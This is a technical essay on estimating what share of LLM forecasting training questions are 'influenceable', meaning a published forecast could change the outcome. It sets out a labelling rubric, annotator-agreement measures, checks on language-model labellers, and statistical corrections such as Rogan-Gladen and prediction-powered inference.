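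Repeated questions probably explain much of the difference. Nel kept at most two questions from any recurring series, whereas Dai and colleagues describe no such limit, so a market that reopens every day could appear in their set dozens of times. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test in which language models traded on Kalshi, weather made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled contracts, because the exchange offers so many short-lived temperature contracts. Weather made up 3% of Nel's sample.

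These Kalshi counts all come from evaluation questions, but the exchange has also supplied training questions. Chai and colleagues trained on Kalshi and Polymarket questions alongside ones they generated, using 1,646 for supervised training and 680 for reinforcement learning. Their reward came from a language model's grades rather than from outcomes. Because Kalshi's subjects vary widely, it is unsafe to guess the mix in those questions from counts of another Kalshi sample.

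A source's share of a question bank can differ from its share of the questions used in a test and of the forecasts made on them. Half of the questions in Karger and colleagues' bank are built from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. But each test round aims to draw equally from nine sources, so ACLED supplies only about a ninth of the single questions (the round also includes pairs of questions). It accounts for nearly a fifth of the forecasts on those single questions, because forecasters make predictions for eight dates on each dataset question but only one prediction on each platform question.

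The smaller benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) has 334 questions, including 112 about politics and 82 about economics and finance. *WorldReasoner* (2026), also smaller, has 345 questions, 248 from news articles and the rest from Polymarket. Politics accounts for 26% of the 345 questions and health for 16%, compared with 3% for health in Dai and colleagues' set. Questions written from news may cover health more often than market questions do, though the two sets also define their categories differently.

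### How far a count narrows the share

The influenceable share is a weighted average. Each category contributes its fraction of the questions, multiplied by the fraction of that category that is influenceable:

influenceable share = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is a category's fraction of the set, and s is the influenceable fraction within that category. Published category counts give w for every category but not s, which could be anything from 0 to 1 in each. Without further assumptions, the influenceable share of the whole set could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

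Nel's sample is a convenient example because it has a separate category for "mentions", questions about whether someone will say a given word. Suppose, for illustration, that every mentions question is influenceable and every sports and weather question is insulated.

| Category | Questions | Percentage | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 19 | 6.3% | All influenceable |
| Sports | 83 | 27.7% | All insulated |
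| Climate and weather | 9 | 3.0% | All insulated |
| Politics | 55 | 18.3% | None |
| Entertainment | 47 | 15.7% | None |
| Companies | 30 | 10.0% | None |
| Elections | 24 | 8.0% | None |
| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 3.7% | None |
| Financials | 8 | 2.7% | None |
| World | 6 | 2.0% | None |
| Economics | 4 | 1.3% | None |
| Social | 3 | 1.0% | None |
| Science and technology | 1 | 0.3% | None |

(Nel's list of categories adds up to 299. The missing question, on science and technology, appears in his results.)

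If none of the 189 questions without an assumption is influenceable, the share is 19 out of 300, or 6.3%. If all 189 are, it is 208 out of 300, or about 69%. The count and the two assumptions leave a range of 63 percentage points.

Both assumptions also have exceptions. A mentions question would be insulated if the executive read from a script finished before anyone published a forecast about its wording. A sports question may ask whether a club will sack its manager, and the owners could well notice a forecast that they will.

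If we further assume that all the election questions are influenceable and all the entertainment questions are insulated, the range narrows to between 14% and 54%, which is still too wide to be much use. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from questions about politics and companies, where a blanket assumption would be hardest to defend.

The influenceable share is even harder to estimate for the training set from Dai and colleagues. It has no category for mentions, so a question about a politician's choice of words would probably go under politics. If we assume only that its sports questions are all insulated, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 96%. Politics affects the share most because it is the largest category. It contributes 11 percentage points if 20% of its questions are influenceable, and 43 if 80% are.

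### Why one category contains both kinds

One political question might ask whether a court will strike down a law in a ruling scheduled for Thursday, and another whether a party's leader will survive a challenge. The judges may have decided the case weeks ago, so the ruling is probably insulated from forecasts. In the leadership contest, legislators may want to be on the winning side, so if they read that the leader has only a 20% chance of surviving, some may abandon her and make her defeat more likely.

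Economics questions also differ in whether a forecast can influence the outcome. A forecast made the day before an inflation release cannot change the result, because the statistics office has already collected last month's prices. A forecast of a share price can influence the price if investors read it and trade on it. The size of the effect depends on how many investors trust the forecast and how much they trade, so some share price questions may be easier to influence than others.

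Karger and colleagues' bank has 899 questions on economics and business. Of these, 509 come from Yahoo! Finance, 166 from FRED, a database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and 224 from forecasting platforms. The category total doesn't determine the influenceable share, which would be 57% if only the Yahoo! Finance questions were influenceable and 18% if only the FRED questions were.

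Finer categories would separate some of these cases. Karkar and Chopra divide finance into five parts, including "Markets & Trading" and "Economic Indicators", so the share price and the inflation release would fall into different categories. They also separate elections from government structure. But a question about who will win an election belongs under elections both a month before the vote, when it can be influenceable, and after the polls have closed, when it can be insulated.

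Sorting by template can work better than sorting by subject. Karger and colleagues use one template to ask whether the number of protests in a country will rise by at least 10% over the current month's value. A labeller could consider once whether people would join a protest because a forecast led them to expect a crowd, then check whether the answer differs by country. ACLED questions make up half the bank and follow only a few templates, so a labeller could learn more about the bank's influenceable share from a few such judgements than from all its subject labels. The labeller would need to judge the 55 politics questions in Nel's sample one at a time.

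## How can people or a classifier label a question as influenceable?

A labeller has to imagine how people would respond to forecasts that nobody has published. A rubric makes these judgements more consistent by having every labeller consider the same points in the same order. No standard rubric for influence seems to exist. The one proposed below combines the definition of the response function with Nechepurenko's conditions for prediction markets.

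### A rubric

The labeller first needs a publication scenario for the dataset. A reasonable default is:

> A forecaster publishes one probability on the forecast date. The public trusts the forecaster about as much as it trusts a large prediction market. News outlets report the probability, which stays online until the question resolves.

An auditor who cares about a particular use of forecasts can write a different scenario. For example, if only a hedge fund's clients receive the probability, many political questions become insulated, but some questions about share prices remain influenceable.

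The labeller then works through three questions:

1. Who could change the outcome, and would any of them see the forecast?
2. Would they have time to act before the question resolves, and would a different number give them a reason to act differently?
3. How far could they move the result?

The labeller can mark a question as insulated and stop if nobody could change the outcome, or if the people who could wouldn't see the forecast or wouldn't respond to it. For a question about tomorrow's temperature, the labeller can stop at the first step because nobody could change the temperature.

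For the third step, it helps to list the audiences separately. Nechepurenko writes the total response to a market price as a sum over elites, media, voters and traders, with each group's response weighted by how much the group contributes to the outcome. Each voter may respond weakly, but voters have a large weight in an election, so a labeller shouldn't dismiss them.

To grade the size of the effect, the labeller imagines publishing forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90%, and judges the event's probability under each. The grade depends on the largest gap between those three probabilities:

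- **None:** less than 1 percentage point.
- **Slight:** 1 to 10 points.
- **Substantial:** more than 10 points.

In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% were both self-consistent, so the gap is 80 points. The 50% forecast is included for questions like Chan's election, where the response changes direction and a labeller who compared only 10% with 90% could miss it.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and nobody can reliably tell a gap of 9 points from one of 11. But the cut-offs ensure that two people who write "slight" mean roughly the same thing. Questions labelled "none" are insulated, and those labelled "slight" or "substantial" are influenceable. An auditor should also report the share labelled "substantial", since it depends less on where labellers put the boundary between "none" and "slight".

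Nechepurenko also uses a threshold, calling a market price socially consequential only if its effect on the outcome, multiplied by the price's volatility, exceeds some minimum. The rubric uses the three fixed forecasts instead of volatility. Otherwise, a question about a run on a sound bank would look insulated simply because the market price for a run had stayed at 2%.

The labeller also records the direction of the forecast's influence. A question is self-fulfilling if a higher forecast makes the event more likely, self-defeating if it makes the event less likely, and mixed if the direction changes over the range of possible forecasts.

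Finally, the labeller can answer "unclear" for either the size or the direction. For size, this should mean that both "none" and "substantial" are plausible, or that an essential fact such as the forecast date is missing. Without that restriction, people would probably use "unclear" for every mild doubt, and many political questions would get that label. The labeller should also note what information would resolve the uncertainty.

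### Eight real questions

The table applies the rubric to eight questions from the forecasting literature. The first is from Turtel and colleagues, the second from OpenForesight, and the next three from Karkar and Chopra. The last three are from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trains and tests a forecasting system on questions collected from five forecasting platforms. Each label is for the default scenario and a forecast made soon after the question opened.

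| Question | Who could change the outcome | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Trump say "Ukraine" 20+ times during Macron presser today? | Trump, and reporters through their questions | Slight | Unclear |
| Who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025? (paraphrased) | The president and parliament | Slight | Self-fulfilling |
| S&P 500 above 6050 on June 13? | Investors | Slight | Self-fulfilling |
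| Tariffs on China above 150% by end of June? | The US administration | Unclear | Unclear |
| Will MATS applications open in March? | The organisers of MATS, an academic programme | None | Not applicable |
| Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023? | SpaceX and its regulators | None | Not applicable |
| Will the FDA approve more novel drugs in 2016 than in 2015? (paraphrased) | The FDA and drug companies | None | Not applicable |
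| Will this video reach 100k views by the EOD? | Anyone who can watch it | Substantial | Self-fulfilling |

Careful annotators could disagree about several of these. Trump can decide the outcome of the first question by himself, and he has a few hours to do it. One annotator may think he would never see the forecast, or wouldn't care, and choose "none". Another may think he would enjoy proving a famous forecaster wrong, and choose "substantial". "Slight" is a compromise between these views, and the direction of the influence depends on whether Trump would rather confirm the forecast or defy it. The forecast could also influence the outcome through reporters, if they read that the probability is 90% and ask about Ukraine more often as a result.

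The disagreement about Ukraine's prime minister is mostly about timing. The president nominates a candidate, and parliament then votes on the appointment. Weeks before the nomination, a forecast that names a front-runner might persuade rivals to give up. By the morning of the vote, the same forecast could change very little. Two annotators who assume different forecast dates will give different labels even if they agree about Ukrainian politics.

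The S&P 500 question opened two days before it resolved, when the index was around 6,000, so the index needed to rise by about 0.8% to finish above 6,050. For a rough estimate, suppose that two-day changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.4%. If a bullish forecast led investors to push the index up by a lasting 0.1%, the probability of finishing above 6,050 would rise by about 2 percentage points, which counts as "slight". An annotator who expects professional traders to reverse the whole push would answer "none".

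The tariff question is unclear because plausible responses to a forecast could affect the outcome in opposite ways. A forecast of 90% could frighten investors and make the administration back down, or it could make a further increase seem normal and easier to announce. The administration could also ignore the forecast. The wording adds another problem, which came up in the output of one of the models Karkar and Chopra tested. Anti-dumping duties on particular Chinese products can exceed 150%, and if those counted, the answer might depend on a technical trade case instead of a presidential decision.

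The MATS and Starship questions are easier to label, although a small group of people has a lot of control over each outcome. The MATS organisers choose when to open applications, but a forecast gives them little reason to change their calendar. SpaceX had already called off one Starship launch because of a frozen valve, and a forecast can't fix a fault like that. Control over an outcome makes influence possible only if the forecast gives the people in control a reason to act differently.

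The question about the video's views is the most influenceable in the table. People who read that the video will probably reach 100,000 views may watch it to see why, and each of them adds a view. Halawi and colleagues used this question in a prompt as an example of a question to throw out.

### Labelling by people

Annotators should begin with a few dozen practice questions that come with agreed labels and reasons. Pairs that differ in one respect are especially useful, such as an election question asked a month before the vote and the same question asked after the polls have closed. The practice questions shouldn't count towards any measure of agreement, because the annotators have seen the agreed labels.

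During the real labelling, annotators should see each question's forecast date, background and resolution rules, but not its outcome. Someone who knows that a bank collapsed will find it easier to imagine depositors panicking over a forecast. Two annotators should independently label every question, or at least a random sample if labelling all of them twice costs too much.

The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of questions to which they give the same label. But two people who labelled at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

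κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used the labels at their own observed rates but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that Ana and Ben label 100 questions, with "slight" and "substantial" combined into "influenceable":

| | Ben: influenceable | Ben: insulated | Total |
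|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: influenceable | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Ana: insulated | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 questions, so pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would answer "influenceable" with probability 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 and "insulated" with probability 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875. These sum to a pₑ of 0.575, so kappa is 0.225 / 0.425, or about 0.53.

Kappa can be low even when the percentage of agreement is high, especially if influenceable questions are rare. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that 2 questions are influenceable and 88 are insulated, and each also flags 5 questions as influenceable that the other calls insulated. They agree on 90% of the questions, but kappa is about 0.23. They agree on only 2 of the 12 questions that at least one of them flagged, so most of their agreement is on the easy cases, which both call insulated.

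A weighted kappa is more informative for the graded labels because it treats a disagreement between "none" and "substantial" as worse than one between "none" and "slight". "Unclear" answers don't fit on that scale, so it is better to report them separately.

Two annotators can report different shares even when their kappa is good. In the first example, Ana calls 35% of the questions influenceable and Ben calls 25%. If Ana has a lower threshold for what counts as a reason to act, labeling more questions won't remove the difference.

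The annotators, or a third person, should then go through the disagreements. How they resolve each one depends on its cause:

- If the annotators assumed different facts, such as different dates for a parliamentary vote, they can look up the right one.
- If they read the scenario differently, they should clarify the rubric and relabel every question that the change affects.
- If they agree on the facts and the scenario but expect people to behave differently, there may be nothing to look up. The adjudicator can choose a final label but should keep both originals.

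The third kind of disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the response function. If the adjudicator keeps only the final labels, the dataset will make the labellers seem more certain than they were.

### Labelling by a language model

Researchers already use language models to sort forecasting questions by topic and quality. Halawi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo each question and its background, and told it to choose one of 11 categories and output only the category.

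The researchers used a second prompt to find text that didn't look like a yes/no forecasting question. The prompt contained five examples to flag and three to keep. The model had to write brief thoughts before its verdict and answer "ok" when in doubt. They then checked the questions by hand and removed bad ones the model had missed.

The rule for doubtful cases could considerably change the measured share of influenceable questions. If a prompt told the model to answer "none" when in doubt, every doubtful question would lower that share. With the "unclear" option, those questions can be counted separately.

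Karkar and Chopra filtered the questions in two passes. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted questions into categories and marked the rest as irrelevant, which left about 700. The second used a stricter prompt that required a true-or-false verdict on relevance and a one-sentence reason, in machine-readable JSON.

The record puts the verdict before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason that comes second can't inform the verdict unless the model has already reasoned about it privately. An influence prompt should therefore ask for the reasoning first. It should include the publication scenario, the rubric, the full question with its dates, and several labelled examples, and then ask for these fields in order:

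1. The event, as the model understands it.
2. The people who could change the outcome.
3. Whether they would see the forecast, have time to act and have a reason to.
4. The event's probability if the published forecast were 10%, 50% or 90%.
5. Any missing fact that could change the answer.

For the S&P question, the model might give probabilities of 33%, 34% and 36%. A program would find that the largest gap is 3 points and assign the label "slight, self-fulfilling". Because a program assigns the label, the auditor can change the cut-offs later without running the model again. The probabilities are still guesses, not measurements.

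The first field helps catch misunderstandings. When Karkar and Chopra gave a model news articles along with the MATS question, it misread MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show. A labelling model that made the same mistake would base its label on the wrong organisers, and an auditor who saw only that label might not notice.

### Checking the model's labels

An auditor needs human labels to check the model's labels. People should label a random sample of questions without seeing the model's answers, and the auditor should keep those questions separate from any used to improve the prompt. Overall accuracy isn't enough to judge the model, because if 10% of the questions are influenceable, a model that labels every question insulated is right 90% of the time but finds none of the influenceable ones.

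It is better to report the share of influenceable questions the model finds and the share of insulated ones it flags by mistake. This takes a fairly large sample, because 300 randomly chosen questions might include only 30 influenceable ones. If the model finds 24 of those 30, its detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The auditor can make the estimate more precise by checking extra questions that the model flagged, but must also check some that it didn't flag, since any influenceable questions it missed will be among them. These error rates can then help correct the estimated share of influenceable questions in the dataset.

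The auditor can also test the model by making small edits to questions. For example, moving an election question's forecast date from a month before the vote to an hour after the polls close should change the label to "none". If it doesn't, the model is probably labeling the question by its subject instead of applying the rubric.

Comparing two models' labels is cheaper than asking people, but much less informative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used two independent language-model runs to sort Metaculus questions into seven topics and reported a kappa of 0.836. That is strong agreement about topics, but it doesn't show that two runs would agree about influence, which requires a judgement about how people would behave, such as whether a party leader would read the forecast.

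Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. If two models assume that all sports questions are insulated, they will both mislabel a question about whether a club will sack its manager, and this will raise their kappa. In Spiro's main experiment, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 resolved questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These were forecasting errors, so the correlation for labelling errors may differ. But the result shows that models from three different companies can make similar mistakes, so a second model is a poor substitute for human labels.

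### Prices that stay where someone pushes them

Some published measures could be mistaken for influence labels. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

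Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders and in markets where another platform published a probability for the same event. A follow-up experiment gave broadly similar results in markets where traders could exchange the market's currency for dollars.

This shows that a forecast can affect later forecasts, but an influence label is about the event itself, which may not respond at all. Labeling questions by persistence could even favor the less influenceable ones, because the markets that are easiest to move have few traders and probably few readers.

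The experiment does support one assumption in the default scenario, that a changed number can stay public long enough for people to act on it. But Rasooly and Rozzi think their changes may have lasted because they were small enough to leave the prices looking plausible. Readers may not believe a forecast of 90% when everyone else says 2%, so a labeller shouldn't assume that the most extreme forecast has the largest effect.

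Comparing how often the events in these markets happened after a "yes" bet and after a "no" bet would not reliably detect a response slope of 0.2. The bets put the two groups' prices only 10 points apart, so with that slope the outcome rates would differ by 2 percentage points. If each group had a third of the markets, the standard error on that difference would be about 4 points.

### Outcomes that someone can manipulate

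A trader can also change an outcome without using a forecast. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over five minutes. After the contracts launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each contract settled. The price then partly reversed, which suggests that traders were pushing it to win their bets.

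Some of the pushes seem to have worked. A side with a 90% to 100% chance in the market just before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large burst of trading went against it. The researchers couldn't observe anyone's intentions, so they used profits to identify 821 accounts as likely manipulators.

In August, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, soon using the average over the last 60 seconds, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in an equal period after it. Changing how a contract settles can therefore almost eliminate manipulation while doing little to change whether people respond to a published forecast.

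Under the rubric, a five-minute Bitcoin question would probably be labeled "none" or "slight", because few people could read a forecast and trade on it before the contract settled. The question was still easy to manipulate. In an epidemic, no trader can easily change the number of infections, but a frightening forecast might change it by keeping a whole city at home.

### The US listing standard

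An auditor might also look for ready-made labels in US law, which has its own test for event contracts. Under Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation", according to the federal regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Exchanges can certify new contracts themselves or ask their regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), for approval. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* refers them to guidance on what information to provide, if requested, to show that they comply.

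CFTC staff reminded exchanges of this duty in March 2026 (Mondo Visione, *CFTC Staff Issues Prediction Markets Advisory*, 2026). On 22 September, they warned about "mention markets", where people bet on whether someone will say certain words, attend an event or interact with another person (Keely, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, 2026).

The Trump question is exactly this kind of contract. According to the National Law Review's *Don’t Mention It… The CFTC Places New Guardrails on Mention Markets*, staff may presume that such contracts are readily susceptible to manipulation and expect exchanges to provide stronger evidence before listing them. Exchanges can try to rebut the presumption. The staff would consider:

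- whether the person has legal or professional duties that discourage them from manipulating the outcome,
- whether outsiders could put pressure on that person,
- whether the public can independently verify what happened, and
- how good the exchange's own rules and surveillance are.

The point about outside pressure overlaps with whether a forecast can influence the outcome. The staff's example is a podcast host whose audience can get him to say a catchphrase by submitting a question or paying for a mention. A prominent forecast that he will say it might have the same effect. The other considerations have much less to do with forecasts. For example, strict trading rules might stop the host from betting on himself, but they wouldn't stop him from reading a forecast and saying the catchphrase because of it.

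The listing standard would also miss many influenceable questions. The National Law Review describes election results as outside the control of any single person, which makes them less of a concern than mention markets. But an election a month away can be influenceable because many donors, journalists and voters may each respond a little to a forecast. An auditor who used the standard as a label would count the Trump question as influenceable but not the election.

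A separate CFTC proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), deals with whether a contract is contrary to the public interest. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the proposal favours contracts on final scores and season-long statistics over those that depend on one person's actions. One factor in the proposal is how useful a contract is for discovering prices and gathering information. A contract could do well on that factor because many people rely on its price, which can also make a question influenceable.

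## How do labels become a share with an error bar?

An auditor who can't label a whole training set by hand has to estimate its influenceable share. If people label a random sample, the estimate has sampling error. A classifier can label every question, but it will get some wrong. Combining the hand labels with the classifier's usually gives a more precise estimate.

### Sampling error

Suppose that 10% of the questions in a large set are influenceable, and people label 400 of them chosen at random. The standard error of the estimated share is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, in each direction. Halving that margin would take 1,600 labels. The margin is a little smaller when the sample covers much of the set. For the 1,028 training events in *ALPHABET*, 400 labels would give a margin of about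 2.3 points.

Stratified sampling helps when the influenceable questions are concentrated in a few categories. The auditor divides the set into groups, called strata, samples each one separately, and weights each result by the group's fraction of the set. Suppose a fifth of the questions are about leadership contests and financial markets, and 42% of these are influenceable, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share is still 10%. Taking 80 labels from the first group and 320 from the second, in proportion to their sizes, reduces the margin to 2.5 points. Taking 187 from the first and 213 from the second reduces it to 2.1 points, because extra labels reduce the margin more in the group where the answers are harder to predict.

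A classifier's scores can also define the strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on four datasets of human judgements about language-model answers. They sorted the answers into ten bins by automatic score, sampled each bin in proportion to its size, and took a weighted average of the human labels. Applying the best fixed correction based on the scores to this average reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. For influence, the score could be the largest gap between the model's three probabilities under the rubric.

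Uneven sampling sometimes helped more, but it could make the estimate less precise when the scores were confident but wrong. In the example above, if 10% of the supposedly safe group were influenceable, the split of 187 and 213 would be slightly less precise than the proportional one.

Ten bins can be too many when influenceable questions are rare. A bin with 40 labels may contain no influenceable questions, and the usual formula then treats its share as exactly zero. But a bin where 7% of questions are influenceable would also yield none in a sample of 40 about one time in 20. Merging sparse bins before computing the interval is safer.

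Thinking Machines' download has about six yes/no questions per event, so an auditor might save reading time by drawing events at random and labelling all their questions. If the labels within an event mostly agree, though, each extra question adds little information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per event and ρ is the correlation between their labels. With six questions and a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 5, so the 400 labels give only as much information as about 80 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 6.6 points.

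Drawing individual questions at random avoids this loss if the auditor only wants to estimate the share in that dataset. The loss returns if the auditor wants to generalize to future questions from the same source. A cluster bootstrap accounts for it by resampling whole events many times, recomputing the share each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Ye and colleagues used this method for their forecasting scores.

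Sometimes a cluster should cover more than one event. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, generated 1,499 questions, 121 of them on Gaza war diplomacy. They found no duplicates among the pairs they checked within each topic, but one judgement about whether the negotiators read forecasts could still determine dozens of labels.

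### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier's sensitivity is the fraction of influenceable questions that it flags. Its specificity is the fraction of insulated questions that it correctly leaves unflagged. The share it flags therefore mixes correct flags with false ones:

flagged share = share × sensitivity + (1 − share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978:

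share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 12% of questions, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected share is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 questions, about 93 are influenceable, and the classifier flags 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 insulated ones, for a total of 120 flags.

If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the corrected share falls to 2.9%. The drop is large because most questions are insulated, so even a low rate of false flags produces many of them. At a specificity of 0.88, false flags alone would account for the whole 12%, and below that the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a classifier of similar peer-review comments, sets such estimates to zero. The correction can't work for a classifier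 that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language-model judge meant to find defects in transaction agents flagged none.

The auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected share:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + s² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

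Here p is the flagged share among n machine-labelled questions, s is the corrected share, se is sensitivity and sp is specificity. The human-labelled sample contains m₁ influenceable questions and m₀ insulated ones.

Suppose the classifier labels 10,000 questions and people label another 300, judging 28 influenceable and 272 insulated. The corrected share is 9.3%, with a margin of 3.7 points. More machine labels would barely reduce that margin, because the first term is only about 5% of the total in the brackets. The 300 human labels alone would give a margin of 3.3 points, so in this example the auditor would do better to ignore the classifier. Lee and colleagues show how the classifier's accuracy and the true share determine when the correction improves on human labels alone.

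The denominator is the square of Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one, so the interval widens quickly as J falls. A correction can remove the bias and still leave an estimate too uncertain to use. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two conditions had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

### Combining human and machine labels

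Prediction-powered inference measures the classifier's average error directly on a human-labelled sample, then subtracts it from the average machine label over the large set. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for an average, this is the difference estimator, a method long used in survey sampling.

In the running example, the machine flags 12% of the 10,000 questions. In the human-labelled sample of 300, it flags 36 questions and people find 28 influenceable, so it overcounts by 8 in 300, or 2.7 percentage points. The auditor can subtract that from 12% to get 9.3%, without estimating sensitivity or specificity.

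A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the estimate relies on the machine:

share = human share + λ × (machine share in the large set − machine share in the human sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine's labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine's labels are biased. In this example, the best λ is about 0.58. If the machine had flagged 15% of the human sample but only 12% of the large set, the sample would probably contain too many influenceable questions, so PPI++ would lower the share estimated from the human labels by just under 2 percentage points.

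Variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow a direct comparison of the methods on this example:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | ±3.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±3.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.9 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±2.5 |

With PPI++, the 300 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 530 human labels would give without the machine's labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes/no labels, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

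Stratifying and correcting can be combined. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) make a separate estimate in each stratum, with its own λ, then average the estimates, weighted by stratum size. This would suit a classifier that is reliable on weather questions and poor on political ones. Given what Liu and colleagues found, though, a weighted average of human labels from score bins is a sensible place to start.

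Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labelled sample drawn at random from the same population as the machine-labelled questions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) also warns against "double-dipping", which means training the classifier on the same labels used to correct it. Double-dipping makes the classifier's errors look too small and the interval too narrow. Tuning a labelling prompt on the human-labelled questions carries the same risk.

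The Rogan-Gladen correction can transfer better between datasets. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the human-labelled questions have a different mix from the target set, provided that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. That is a strong condition. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested one language model as a grader of two other models' answers to biology questions, and the grader's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. An influence classifier could work well on Polymarket questions and badly on questions generated from news, so an auditor should collect some human labels from every dataset.

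All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so none of them can remove a gap like the one between Ana's share and Ben's. The auditor should compute the share from each annotator's labels and report both shares.

### What to count

The influenceable share also depends on the unit counted, and switching units can change the share by much more than the sampling error. For example, a training set might have two elections and eight football matches. Each election has five questions, one per candidate, and ten forecast dates. Each match has three questions and three forecast dates. The elections are influenceable on every date, and the matches are insulated. On each date, the model forecasts all of an event's outcomes together, as in *ALPHABET*, and produces 16 rollouts, the number Ye and colleagues used.

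| Unit | Elections | Matches | Influenceable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Questions | 10 | 24 | 29% |
| Event-date tasks | 20 | 24 | 45% |
| Rollouts | 320 | 384 | 45% |
| Rollouts weighted by size of advantage | 32 | 15.4 | 68% |

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group. Rollouts with larger advantages, positive or negative, have more effect on the model's parameters. The last row assumes a typical advantage of 0.10 in size for the elections and 0.04 for the matches. If those two numbers were swapped, the share would be 25%. If all 16 rollouts give the same forecast in the same format, their advantages are zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, however influenceable it is.

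The training method also affects this weighting. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would make the two kinds of task count about equally and bring the share back to roughly 45%. Ye and colleagues left out this step because they found it distorts the probabilities the model learns to report.

The last row comes closest to measuring what changes the model, but it is still an approximation because the update also depends on how many tokens each rollout contains and how the training program averages over them. The size of the parameter change that each task produces would be a better measure, but only the developer can record it, it varies during training, and changes from different tasks can partly cancel. An outsider can still report shares by event, question and task from the same set of labels.

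The classifier's error rates have to be measured on the same unit as the flagged share. *Catching One in Five* combines a detection rate measured per pattern of defects with a flagged share measured per conversational turn, so it presents its corrected figures as rough illustrations. An auditor would make the same mistake by measuring sensitivity on events and applying it to a flagged share of questions.

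### Reporting slopes as well as a share

In a single share, a barely influenceable question counts the same as a highly influenceable one. Suppose 10% of the questions in each of two datasets are influenceable. Moving the published forecast from 10% to 90% raises the probability of each influenceable event by 2 points in the first dataset and by 40 in the second. The average response slopes for these questions are 0.025 and 0.5, so forecasts could steer outcomes much more in the second dataset.

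Reporting the distribution of slopes alongside the share would therefore be better. The rubric's three imagined forecasts already provide two slopes per question. For the S&P 500 question, the model's guesses of 33%, 34% and 36% give slopes of 0.025 and 0.05. For Chan's election, the slope between forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 is about −0.65.

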